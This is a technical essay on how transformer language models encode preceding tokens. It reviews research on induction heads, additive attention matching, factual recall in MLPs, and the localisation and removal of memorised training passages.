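Training only rewards predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why the model would store a copy of "Jones" at "resigned". The copy may do little to predict the word after "resigned", but it becomes useful when a later position attends to "resigned".

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the training signal behind the vector at one position into three parts:

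- The direct part comes from predicting the next token at that position.
- The pre-cached part comes from predictions at later positions, which use the vector through attention.
- The shared part comes from computations that don't involve this vector at all. It still affects the vector because the model applies the same weights at every position.

Rofin and colleagues tested pre-caching on a task that needs an induction-like circuit. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. Knowing that the preceding token was "A" doesn't help the model predict the first half, but the model needs that information to predict the second. When the researchers blocked the pre-cached signal, two-layer models could not learn the task, whether or not they used the same weights at all positions.

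Blocking the signal also raised loss from 2.53 to 3.29 in small models trained on children's stories. Probes still recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as before, so simple syntax seems to need only the direct signal.

A stored token can therefore help the model both predict the next word and match repeated phrases later. A vector that merges "Martin" and "Jones" into one person may be ideal for prediction, but matching benefits from a copy of each token that the model can read whatever the neighbouring tokens are. Training may favour keeping both the merged vector and the separate copies.

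### Matching two tokens with a sum of scores

If "Jones" occurs a hundred times in the story, a match on one token leaves the head with a hundred places to attend to. It needs to match "Martin" as well. With position-specific subspaces, an induction head can add up one match for each distance, as in the construction by Varre and colleagues. The score from the current position i to an earlier position j is then

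score(i, j) = c₁ · [x(j−1) = x(i)] + c₂ · [x(j−2) = x(i−1)]

Each bracket is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. The score is a sum with no term for the pair "Martin Jones". But the softmax exponentiates the score, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so each match multiplies the attention weight. The head therefore computes something close to a logical AND, even though the residual stream contains no joint term.

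For example, let each match add 5 to the score. One earlier place matches both tokens, and 100 places match only one. The full match has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Each partial match has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, which makes 14,800 for all of them. The full match gets

22,000 / (22,000 + 14,800) ≈ 60 percent

of the attention. This ignores places that match neither token, which have a weight of 1 each. A thousand of them would lower the share to 58 percent.

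With n partial matches and a match strength of c, the share is 1/(1 + n·e⁻ᶜ). It depends heavily on c:

| Strength of each match | Share with 100 partial matches | Share with 10,000 partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 97% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 69% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 94% |

The gap c between the attention scores of a full match and a partial match needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of partial matches, so an additive code is enough for nearly exact matching as long as the head's scores are large. Matching fails when there are more than eᶜ partial matches, which can easily happen in a long text if the last token is a common word such as "the".

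The words that follow the partial matches also matter. If a different word follows each of the 100, none of those words gets more than 0.4 percent of the attention, and "resigned" gets far more. If "said" follows all of them, it gets 40 percent, and with 150 partial matches it would overtake "resigned".

Imperfect separation between tokens is a smaller problem. In the earlier calculation with random directions in 64 dimensions, the dot product of two different tokens was typically about 1/8 in size. At a match strength of 5, a wrong token would then raise or lower the score by about 0.6, compared with an increase of 5 for a real match.

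### The same match with other encodings

If the tokens share one subspace, the vector at each earlier position contains a weighted sum of the two preceding tokens, and the induction head compares it with a similar sum of "Martin" and "Jones". Each token in one sum can then match either token in the other, including the one at the wrong distance.

The table compares the scores, scaled so that a full match always gets 10. The sum with unequal weights uses the look-back-two head's two largest weights, 0.59 and 0.28, with the larger one on the nearer token. The last column assumes the model has a direction for "Martin Jones" and the head reads only that direction.

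| Two tokens before the earlier place | Separate subspaces | Sum, equal weights | Sum, unequal weights | Phrase direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Jones | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Jones Martin | 0 | 10 | 7.7 | 0 |
| (other) Jones | 5 | 5 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Martin (other) | 5 | 5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Jones (other) | 0 | 5 | 3.9 | 0 |

With equal weights, the head can't distinguish "Martin Jones" from "Jones Martin" and attends to both equally. Unequal weights give the right order about nine times as much attention as the reverse. But a place that matches only "Jones" now scores 8.2, so with 100 such places, the full match gets 6 percent of the attention, compared with 60 percent for separate subspaces. Reaching 60 percent would take scores 2.7 times as large. Steeper weights, such as the geometric ones that Rajaraman and colleagues used, distinguish the two orders better but make the token with the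 smaller weight count for even less.

When the model has a direction for the whole phrase, matching on that direction works best. Partial matches add nothing to the score, so the full match gets 99.5 percent of the attention against 100 partial matches. If the model has never learned a name as a unit, every score in the column is zero. Matching on the phrase direction also takes three attention layers, while matching on separate tokens takes only two. The first attention layer brings "Martin" to "Jones", an MLP writes the phrase direction, the second attention layer copies that direction to the next position, and the third does the matching.

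### Stages in training

Models learn to match several tokens in stages. When Varre and colleagues trained a transformer to predict from the last three tokens, its loss fell in steps with long plateaus between them. The first plateau was at the loss of a predictor that uses no earlier tokens, the second at that of one using one token, and the third at that of one using two.

Varre and colleagues proved that such simpler solutions are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes. If a model predicts as well as possible from the last token alone, its errors depend on the second-to-last token, which it ignores, but they average to zero for any given last token. The gradient for each parameter is the average of the error times the sensitivity of the model's predictions to that parameter. If that sensitivity also depends only on the last token, this average is zero, so the gradient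 gives no direction for updating the parameters.

In this construction, the sensitivity does have this property. The head that could supply the token two positions back is switched off, and the second layer ignores that head's block, so slightly changing either one alone has no effect. Positions that get almost no attention also contribute almost nothing to the gradient, because the derivative of a softmax weight shrinks with the weight.

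The proof applies in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large attention scores. It explains why training slows down at these points, but not how long training stays near them or how it moves away. The same argument covers models that match only the token two positions back, so the theorem doesn't explain why models usually learn to match the nearest token first.

In the two-head model that Varre and colleagues trained, both heads first spread their attention evenly and then focused on the previous token. One of them later shifted to the token two back. In an ordinary transformer, a head partway through this shift would write both tokens into the same subspace. The mixed heads that Bushnaq and colleagues found might be partway through such a shift, although heads in real models could attend to several recent tokens for other reasons.

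### Interpolation between shorter and longer matches

Strict matching often predicts poorly in a short text because most two-token contexts have occurred once or not at all, which leaves too few examples of what follows them. In n-gram models, smoothing reduces this problem by mixing in estimates from shorter contexts or adding a small constant to every count.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that an induction head can do both. The head predicts from a weighted count of the tokens that followed earlier contexts, and each weight grows exponentially with the number of matching tokens in the context. In the "Martin Jones" example, one full match against 100 partial ones gets 60 percent of the attention. Ten full matches would get 94 percent, and with none, the partial matches would get nearly all of it. The head therefore shifts towards shorter contexts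 when longer ones are rare, without an explicit rule. Unlike classical methods, it also counts places where only the older token matches.

Many models place a marker at the start of a text. If an induction head gives this marker a fixed weight, the marker can add the same constant to every token's count. With a vocabulary of five tokens and a constant of 1, a token that followed two out of three full matches gets a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 5), or 37.5 percent, instead of 67 percent.

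D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on sequences in which each token depends on the previous two, with a vocabulary of five tokens. They compared a hand-built model in which only the match strengths remained to be set, a trained model that appends head outputs instead of adding them, and a standard two-layer transformer with MLPs and layer normalisation.

In one version of the task, different two-token contexts had unrelated continuations. Without a start marker, the trained models spread attention over partial matches, but with the marker they attended to full matches and the marker. Both strategies predicted nearly as well as possible. An approximate formula in the paper, with its constant set to 1, implies that the best match strength for this version is only about 2 for a 64-token sequence and about 4.4 for 1,000 tokens.

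In the other version, contexts that ended in the same token had similar continuations. All three models did about equally well and clearly beat every method that only adds a constant. They kept using partial matches even with the marker. The learned weights also scored a match on the most recent token higher than a match on the older one, which makes sense because the recent token better predicts what follows in this task. A model with separate subspaces can set these two strengths freely, but in a shared sum, changing them also changes the scores for tokens in the wrong order.

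The experiment is strong evidence that training produces additive matching, but it can't show whether the subspaces stay separate in a large model, because the standard transformer had 64 dimensions and five tokens at three distances need only 15.

### The bridge between early and late heads

Large models have many previous-token heads and many induction heads. Song and colleagues propose that the relevant early heads write to a common low-dimensional subspace and the later heads read from it, rather than each head using its own code. They call this the "common bridge representation" hypothesis.

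Experiments on GPT-2 and several larger models tested whether attention heads share a code, using random blocks of tokens that the model had to repeat. Exchanging the QK matrices among the induction heads reduced the probability of the right token only mildly, whereas replacing them with QK matrices from random other heads reduced it a lot. Exchanging OV matrices among the previous-token heads gave similar results. Heads that used private codes would not be interchangeable in this way.

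For the second test, Song and colleagues estimated the bridge subspace from the induction heads' QK matrices, using 50 dimensions for GPT-2. They then edited a quarter of all attention heads. The model still copied fairly well when these heads could use only the bridge subspace to compute attention, but accuracy fell sharply when they could use everything except that subspace.

Fifty dimensions is close to the size of the 64-dimensional previous-token block that Huang and Hahn found in GPT-2 small. Both results suggest that later heads read the previous token from a small part of the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the write subspaces of heads in one layer overlap little more than random subspaces would. However, they studied a different model, and heads can share the directions that matter for copying while the rest of their output differs.

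The bridge experiments don't show whether the bridge can hold a second token, the one two positions back. Random tokens from a large vocabulary rarely repeat within a short block, so matching one token is enough to find the right place. A text with many repeated words, such as the story about several people called Jones, would be a better test.

### A dispute over random walks on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk in which each word was next to the one before it on the grid. The model learned to continue the walk with a neighbouring word. When they averaged the vectors for each word and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation, the averages also formed a grid. They concluded that the model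 reorganises its representations to reflect the grid and that this enables it to make good predictions.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, an induction circuit predicts "bird" after "apple". Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so this rule always gives a valid step without needing a map. Removing the top induction heads or the top previous-token heads greatly reduced accuracy, while removing random heads had little effect.

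Removing the top 32 previous-token heads destroyed the picture of the grid, but removing the top 32 induction heads did not. The proposed reason is that previous-token heads mix each word's vector with a neighbour's. Over a long walk, the average vector for "apple" becomes "apple" plus a blend of its neighbours. In a toy model, one round of this mixing turned 16 random vectors into a grid.

If this explanation is right, the picture is some evidence that the subspaces for the current and previous token overlap in this model. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, each word's neighbours are all on the opposite colour, so two adjacent words have no neighbour in common. If the previous word went into a completely separate subspace, mixing would therefore give the averages for adjacent words nothing extra in common. Words two steps apart would look alike instead, because they share neighbours.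 Mixing produces a proper grid only if the copy of "bird" at "apple" points partly in the same direction as "bird" itself.

The ablations show that the model needs these heads but don't rule out a second mechanism. With the top induction heads removed, accuracy still rose as the walk got longer, perhaps because weaker induction heads remained. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome reproduced the grid and set out to reconcile the two accounts.

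Other researchers argued in May 2026 that models infer the graph's structure and use induction circuits at the same time. They found that patching late-layer activations from one walk into another almost fully transferred the model's preference for one type of graph. This alone doesn't show that the model inferred the structure, because late activations also contain whatever the induction heads have already predicted. Their stronger evidence is that the model's pattern of predictions is hard to explain by copying individual steps, and that steering failed when they shuffled the graph labels.

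### Copying words instead of tokens

Induction heads can also copy more than one token at a time. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names.

To find concept heads, which carry information about whole words, researchers used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched a head's output from a text that was about to repeat "waxwing" into a text with no repetition, at the position just before "w". If this made "ax" more likely as the token after "w", the head had probably carried information about the whole word. For pairs of random tokens, the largest such effect was at least three times smaller, so these heads don't simply copy any two tokens in a row.

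Feucht and colleagues then disabled each type of head in Llama-2-7b and gave the model lists of words to copy or translate:

| Heads disabled | Copying random tokens | Copying English words | Translation, synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads | Fails | Works | Works |
| Concept induction heads | Works | Works | Much worse |

The model can copy English words by either route, so it still copies them when one is unavailable. When 32 token heads were disabled, the model began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop more compactly. Disabling token heads had similar effects in OLMo-2-7b, but the results were less clear for Pythia-6.9b.

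The concept heads seem to carry meaning. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt that translated a Spanish word into Italian and patched them into a prompt that translated a Japanese word into Chinese. The model then often produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. This is good evidence for joint encodings, because the meaning of "waxwing", a kind of bird, isn't the sum of what the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing" contribute to the meanings of other words.

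Concept heads also match over a variable distance. Suppose a text repeats "the windowpane", and the word splits into "window", "p" and "ane". At the second "the", a token head attends to "window", while a concept head attends to "ane", the end of the word. To match "the", the concept head needs information at "ane" about the token three back. For a two-token word, it would need information about the token two back. Subspaces tied to fixed distances are awkward for this, because the head would have to use a different one for each word length. A feature such as "the token before this word" would work for any word length.

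## What the encoding implies for memorised text and facts

A language model can continue "the quick brown fox jumps" with "over" even if the phrase occurs nowhere else in the prompt. An induction head then has nothing to copy, so the continuation has to come from the weights. The MLPs at "jumps" can read only the vector at that position, so how well they recall the next word depends on how that vector encodes the preceding words.

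Recalling text from training and copying it from the prompt can look the same in a model's output. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) examined passages that Pythia-6.9b could reproduce although they seemed to be very rare in its training text. About 17 percent were number series or repeating strings, which a model can continue from the pattern in the prompt. Another 54 percent were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt.

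The two abilities rely on partly different weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited the MLPs of OLMo-2 7B, reducing its rate of exact recitation on a set of memorised passages from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. The edited model kept 93 to 99 percent of its original accuracy on questions that came with a source text, but only 74 to 86 percent on questions it had to answer from memory.

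### The MLP as an associative memory

An associative memory is a store that returns a value when it receives the matching key. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Counting Hypothesis*, explain how an MLP can work as one. With a bias added, their formula is

MLP(x) = Σ_i g(k_i · x + b_i) · v_i

Here x is the MLP's input vector and g is its activation function. Neuron i has input weights k_i (its key), a bias b_i and output weights v_i (its value). If x is similar to k_i, the neuron fires and adds v_i to the residual stream. To store "over" as the continuation of a phrase, k_i has to match the encoding of the phrase and v_i has to raise the score of "over". If x contains several keys at once, the MLP returns the sum of their values.

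### Predicting from the current token alone

The simplest such memory uses one token as its key. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it gives "States" a high probability after "United" whatever came before. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the weights that make these predictions in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters. They froze each model and trained a mask that set most of its weights to zero, optimising the mask to match the bigram probabilities while keeping few weights.

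About 10 million weights were enough to match the bigram model closely, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, 0.17 percent of the weights outside the embeddings produced surprisals that had a 0.959 correlation with the bigram model's. (A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability.) The method can also find such subsets in untrained models, though with lower correlations, so their existence doesn't prove that a trained model relies on them. Removing the subset from a trained model drastically worsened its predictions, which is better evidence that the model relies on it.

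The first MLP contains the largest share of these weights, and this may be a good place for them. Feucht and colleagues found that at the ends of multi-token words, the separate tokens become harder to read over the early layers, so a lookup that needs the exact current token is most reliable before then.

The full models' predictions differ considerably from bigram predictions. For Pythia 1B, the correlation between the full model's surprisals and the bigram model's is 0.63, so a linear fit to the bigram surprisals explains about 40 percent of the variance. For Pythia 70M, it explains 54 percent. Most of the remaining variance presumably comes from earlier tokens. If the vector is a sum of parts for the current token and earlier ones, the bigram neurons can respond to the current token's part while other neurons add corrections for longer contexts.

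### Tolerant and exact memories

Suppose a neuron stores the continuation of "the quick brown fox jumps", and each of the five tokens adds 1 to its input when it is present at the right distance. With m matching tokens and a threshold of θ, we can scale the neuron's output so that a full match gives 1:

output = ReLU(m − θ) / (5 − θ)

The last column of the table is for the case where an earlier layer has instead replaced the tokens with a single direction for the whole phrase, and the neuron responds only to that direction.

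| Matching tokens | Sum, θ = 0 | Sum, θ = 2 | Sum, θ = 4 | Phrase direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

With a low threshold, the memory still works when one token is changed, so "the quick red fox jumps" still retrieves "over". The same tolerance causes interference. Suppose a full match adds 10 points to a token's score and the threshold θ is 2. If another stored phrase shares four of the five tokens but has a different continuation, that wrong continuation gets 6.7 points, and the right one is still about 28 times as probable. But if two similar phrases have the same wrong continuation, that continuation gets 13.3 points and outscores the right one.

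A phrase direction avoids this interference, but changing one token loses the memory altogether. The additive key gives the same result when θ = 4, because the neuron then computes the logical AND of all five tokens. An additive encoding therefore allows precise recall, but the degree of precision depends on the neuron that reads it, whereas a phrase direction fixes it earlier.

If all five tokens share one subspace with equal weights, "the brown quick fox jumps" is a perfect match too.

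### Names and facts

To recall facts about a person, the model often has to combine several tokens into one key. "Jordan" could be a country or any of many people, and "Michael" narrows it down. A sum of each token's separate contribution is enough for some facts, such as gender, which a first name alone usually indicates. But such a sum can't represent every assignment of facts to names.

Two first names, A₁ and A₂, and two surnames, B₁ and B₂, can form four full names. If each full name's score for "basketball" is the sum of one part for the first name and one for the surname, then A₁B₁ and A₂B₂ have the same total score as A₁B₂ and A₂B₁. If only A₁B₁ and A₂B₂ are basketball players, they therefore can't both score higher than both of the others. The model needs a threshold or some other term that depends on both names together before it can look up the sport.

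*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) describes the best-known account of factual recall, from earlier work by Meng and colleagues. In that account, early MLPs look up many facts at once and write them at the last token of a name. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the relation "is in the country of" comes after the name, so this first lookup cannot depend on it.

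Chughtai and colleagues studied what happens next, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, using 106 prompts covering 10 relations. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over source tokens, so they could calculate how much the subject and the relation each contributed through each head to the score of every possible answer. They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much to the right answer's score as the relation's tokens did, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head if it fell in between.

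Subject heads retrieve facts about the subject regardless of the question. One of them raises the logit for "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads raise the logits of many answers of the right type, such as countries, and MLPs at the last position do the same. When the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, the subject supports "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation supports "Italy" and "Spain". If each contribution adds 3 to an answer's logit, "Italy" gets 6 while "Rome" and "Spain" get 3 each, which makes "Italy" about 20 times as likely as either.

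The lower-ranked answers are also consistent with a sum. When prompted for the country of the Eiffel Tower, the model ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. A sum works well here because few answers are both countries and associated with the Eiffel Tower.

Some of this additivity follows from the architecture, since heads always add their outputs to the stream, but the architecture does not explain why the contributions are nearly independent. Patching the top few relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that their output hardly depends on the subject. Preliminary results suggested that it depends more on the subject in larger models. The vectors at the relation's tokens also contain information about the subject by then, so separating contributions by source token does not fully separate them by content. Most importantly for the encoding, Chughtai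 and colleagues measured sums of scores at the output and did not test whether the early MLPs read the name as a sum of tokens or as a single direction.

A later construction shows that a sum of embeddings can also be the key. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), an MLP receives the sum of a subject embedding and a relation embedding and returns the right answer for every stored fact. It can also recover the relation from the subject and the answer, or the subject from the relation and the answer. The construction uses orthogonal embeddings and three neurons for every possible subject-answer pair, which comes to 300,000 neurons for 1,000 subjects and 100 answers.

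A model that learns "A is B" often fails to complete "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this is partly because training on the first sentence strengthens only the route from A to B. In the terms used here, A is the key and B is the value, and storing that pair does not make B a key.

### How many associations fit

A memory with one neuron per association is wasteful. In GPT-2 small, each neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, so every stored continuation would take 1,536 numbers. Training finds a much better arrangement. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports an experiment that gave each of N inputs a random direction and trained an MLP to return one of 32 outputs for each. The number of associations it could store followed

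N ∝ m · d

where m is the number of neurons and d the number of dimensions. Since m · d is proportional to the number of weights, doubling the weights doubles the capacity. The number of associations per neuron is N/m, which grows in proportion to d. Each neuron therefore takes part in many associations, as the compound-word neurons in Pythia do. Transformers trained on facts with a subject, a relation and an answer showed the same linear trend.

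The random inputs in the MLP experiment resemble phrase directions, since each key is independent of the others. Additive keys can need about as few parameters. According to *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, if the embeddings need not be orthogonal, the number of parameters can grow almost linearly with the number of subject–relation pairs. So we can't infer from the linear law which kind of key a model uses.

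*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) finds that the number of facts a transformer can store grows exponentially with its dimension, so the dimension needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The result was similar when some facts were much more common than others.

A vector can distinguish so many keys because, with random directions, doubling the dimension squares the number of keys that fit at a given level of interference. By the earlier estimate, 2.5 billion phrase directions in 768 dimensions interfere with one another by at most about 0.24 on average. By the same formula, 384 dimensions are enough for 50,000 directions at that level.

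But the weights still have to store the answers. Picking one of 50,000 tokens takes 15.6 bits, so N unrelated facts with single-token answers take 15.6 · N bits. If each parameter has 16 bits, a model needs about one parameter per fact even with perfect compression. The number of facts can therefore keep growing exponentially only if something besides the dimension grows, such as a table with one embedding for each subject.

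### Which tokens trigger a memorised passage

Experiments on long passages test the key more directly, because researchers can change one token and see whether the model still reproduces the passage. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with public training data. Given the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs from that data, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 of them. The researchers then replaced each prompt token in turn with a random one.

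In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, shortened the exact match by 45 tokens. On average, though, memorised continuations were harder to disrupt than others. Tokens near the end of the prompt usually mattered most.

An additive key with unequal weights can also produce the drop of 45, so the drop alone does not establish that the phrase key is brittle. Suppose one rare word adds 3 to a neuron's input, nine common words add 0.5 each, and the threshold is 5. The full prompt gives a response of 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. Removing one common word lowers the response to 2.0, or 80 percent of the original. Removing the rare word lowers the input to 4.5, which is below the threshold, so the response is zero.

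Stoehr and colleagues found an attention head that could supply such weights. Head 2 in layer 1 attends mainly to rare tokens, and its attention correlates at −0.97 with token frequency. They suggest that the model might identify a paragraph by a "bag of its rare words", but did not test this. A simple test would be to shuffle the rare words in the prompt. If the model still recalled the paragraph, the key would contain little information about order. The distance of "email" is already evidence against a key made only of position-specific subspaces, since the residual stream has room for only the nearest few tokens in that form.

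The exact-match measure also exaggerates some failures, because it stops counting at the first wrong token. One memorised newsletter text continues with "three actions in your inbox every week". After a change to the prompt, the model wrote "03" instead of "three actions" and then returned to the memorised text, including sentences that were not in the prompt. The exact match was zero, even though the model reproduced nearly all of the passage.

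Huang and colleagues could better separate memorised text from predictable text because they controlled the training. They continued training two copies of a Pythia model on the same data, adding new passages at regular intervals for one copy and using the other as a control. In the trained 160-million-parameter model, they replaced the vector at one prompt position and layer with a vector from random text, then checked whether later tokens of the passage changed.

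Many later tokens did not depend on any single vector in the prompt, and the share that depended on one fell as the recitation went on. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model memorises only some tokens and fills in the rest by ordinary prediction. The control model, which had never seen the passages, did predict about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly.

Some of the remaining tokens may have another explanation. Each recited token joins the context and can become part of the key for the next one. If the key covers only the last five tokens, by the sixth recited token it contains nothing from the prompt, and changing a vector in the prompt will not directly affect the key. A chain of short memories would therefore also look independent of the prompt. Replacing vectors in the recited part as well as in the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

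The passages with shuffled tokens are more informative about the encoding because they contain few familiar phrases, so a model has hardly any existing phrase directions to use as keys. The models still memorised some shuffled text. After seeing a passage once, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite at most about 12 tokens of ordinary text and about 5 of shuffled text. With repetition, both lengths increased in later versions of the models. Separate contributions from tokens therefore seem to be enough for memorisation, although training could also create new phrase directions. The advantage for ordinary text fits the idea that phrase directions help, but ordinary text is also easier to predict.

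Huang and colleagues also found that most memorised tokens depended on vectors in the middle layers, and they conclude that the trigger is an abstract state rather than a list of exact tokens. That need not mean a joint encoding, because similar words often have similar embeddings. If a synonym's vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the original word's, replacing one of five tokens with a synonym lowers the match from 5 to 4.6. With a threshold of 2, the response is still 87 percent of the maximum.

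### Starting and continuing a recitation

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the connections that start a recitation and those that keep it going. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M could recite perfectly and shortened each prompt until the model's output diverged from the memorised text.

A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43 percent of the total, accounted for most of the model's choice between the memorised token and its usual prediction. Corrupting this circuit also disrupted recitations already under way, reducing accuracy on the memorised token from 97 to about 12 percent. A circuit of only 14 connections accounted for how the model continued a recitation, but it worked poorly for starting one.

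The small circuit may have little to do with memorising whole passages. In one of the test pairs, the memorised text continues "is a Pakistani field" with "hockey", while the comparison text reads "is a Pakistani politician". "Hockey" is a natural continuation of "field" even without memorisation. In such pairs, a few connections that pass on the current token could restore the right answer. Lasy and colleagues were sceptical of the circuit's size. Both circuits also performed badly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the matched texts.

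### Where the memory lies

Studies of different models, with different methods, place memorisation in different layers:

| Source | Model | Where the effect stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | Lower layers, especially head 2 in layer 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia 160M | MLPs in layers 1 and 3, attention in layers 1 and 4 |
| Merullo and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B | MLPs in layers 23 to 25 |

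Even within GPT-Neo, Stoehr and colleagues found that activation patching and gradients identified different components. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites another study in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation without much harm to other abilities. Switching off a layer can stop a recitation whether the layer stores the text, builds the key or only passes on the result. These locations are therefore weak evidence about the geometry of the key.

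Huang and colleagues found, however, that models can memorise passages even when their attention patterns are frozen during training. The heads gather earlier tokens as they did before, so training has to store the passage by changing how other weights process those tokens. This suggests that a memory can rely on the encoding the model already had, but it doesn't show which encoding that is.

The study of loss curvature comes closest to measuring the key. Curvature describes how sharply the model's error rises when a weight changes. Merullo and colleagues split each MLP weight matrix into pieces that read one direction and write one direction, and ranked the pieces by

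curvature of a piece ≈ λ · μ

Here μ measures how much typical activations vary along the direction the piece reads, and λ measures how strongly the error responds along the direction it writes. Average curvature is high for a piece that many texts use but low for a piece that matters greatly for one text in 100,000, even though changing that piece would ruin the model's recall of that text.

At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorised text activated the lower-curvature half of the read directions 23 percent more strongly than other text did. So memorised text makes more use of directions that are seldom active in ordinary text. This would happen if phrases had their own directions, but also if the model used an additive key made of rare words, since the directions for rare words are also seldom active. To distinguish the two, researchers could change the first word, the second word, or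 both in a familiar phrase within a memorised prompt, and measure the input to the neurons that recall the text. With an additive key, changing both words would reduce that input by the sum of the two separate reductions, whereas with a phrase direction, changing the second word would reduce it no further once the first had changed. None of these studies made such paired changes.

### Removing a memorised passage

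Developers may want to remove memorised passages from a model for privacy or copyright reasons. Stoehr and colleagues trained GPT-Neo to make memorised continuations unlikely while changing only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients. This worked at least as well as changing all the weights, but changing a random 0.1 percent did not.

Huang and colleagues tested this method and two others with altered prompts. Some prompts started or stopped at a different place in the passage, and others had a word replaced by a similar one. The table gives the average number of memorised tokens the model still produced, out of 50:

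| Removal method | Original prompt | Different start or end | Similar word substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against the passage | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| The same, changing few weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the first two methods, the share of passages the model could still recite in full rose from 22 to 56 percent. Part of this increase comes from the scoring, because Huang and colleagues tried about 1,000 altered prompts per passage and counted the longest match, though an attacker could do the same. Removing neurons was more robust, but it often made the model repeat itself.

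An altered prompt brings back more of the passage than the original prompt does, even though it matches the original key less well. One explanation is that the training left the memory in place and added a narrower response that cancels it. Suppose the memory has a threshold of 2 out of five tokens, and the cancelling neuron has a threshold of 4. On the original prompt, both give 1 and cancel out. If one token changes, the memory still gives 0.67 and the cancelling neuron gives 0. A prompt that ends further into the passage could avoid the cancelling response in a similar way, because it starts the recall at a later point. Lasy and colleagues suggest that safeguards should target the trigger instead of the stored text, but if the trigger still works after changes like these, safeguards would have to cover many variants of it.

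Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature pieces from the matrices through which three MLPs read the residual stream. Their method did not need a list of passages to forget, although they used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. On a separate test set of historical quotations, it reduced exact recitation to 16 percent, compared with 60 percent for a method trained to forget particular passages.

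The broader edit also damaged other knowledge. Accuracy on mathematical tasks fell to between 66 and 74 percent of its original level. In one word problem, the edited model produced the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit had little effect on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent. Rare facts and memorised passages seem to depend on similar, seldom-used directions, so it is hard to remove all the memorised passages and keep the rare facts.

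Even perfectly removing a memorised passage from a model would not stop the model from producing parts of it. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the control model, which had never seen the text, correctly predicted a quarter of the memorised tokens.
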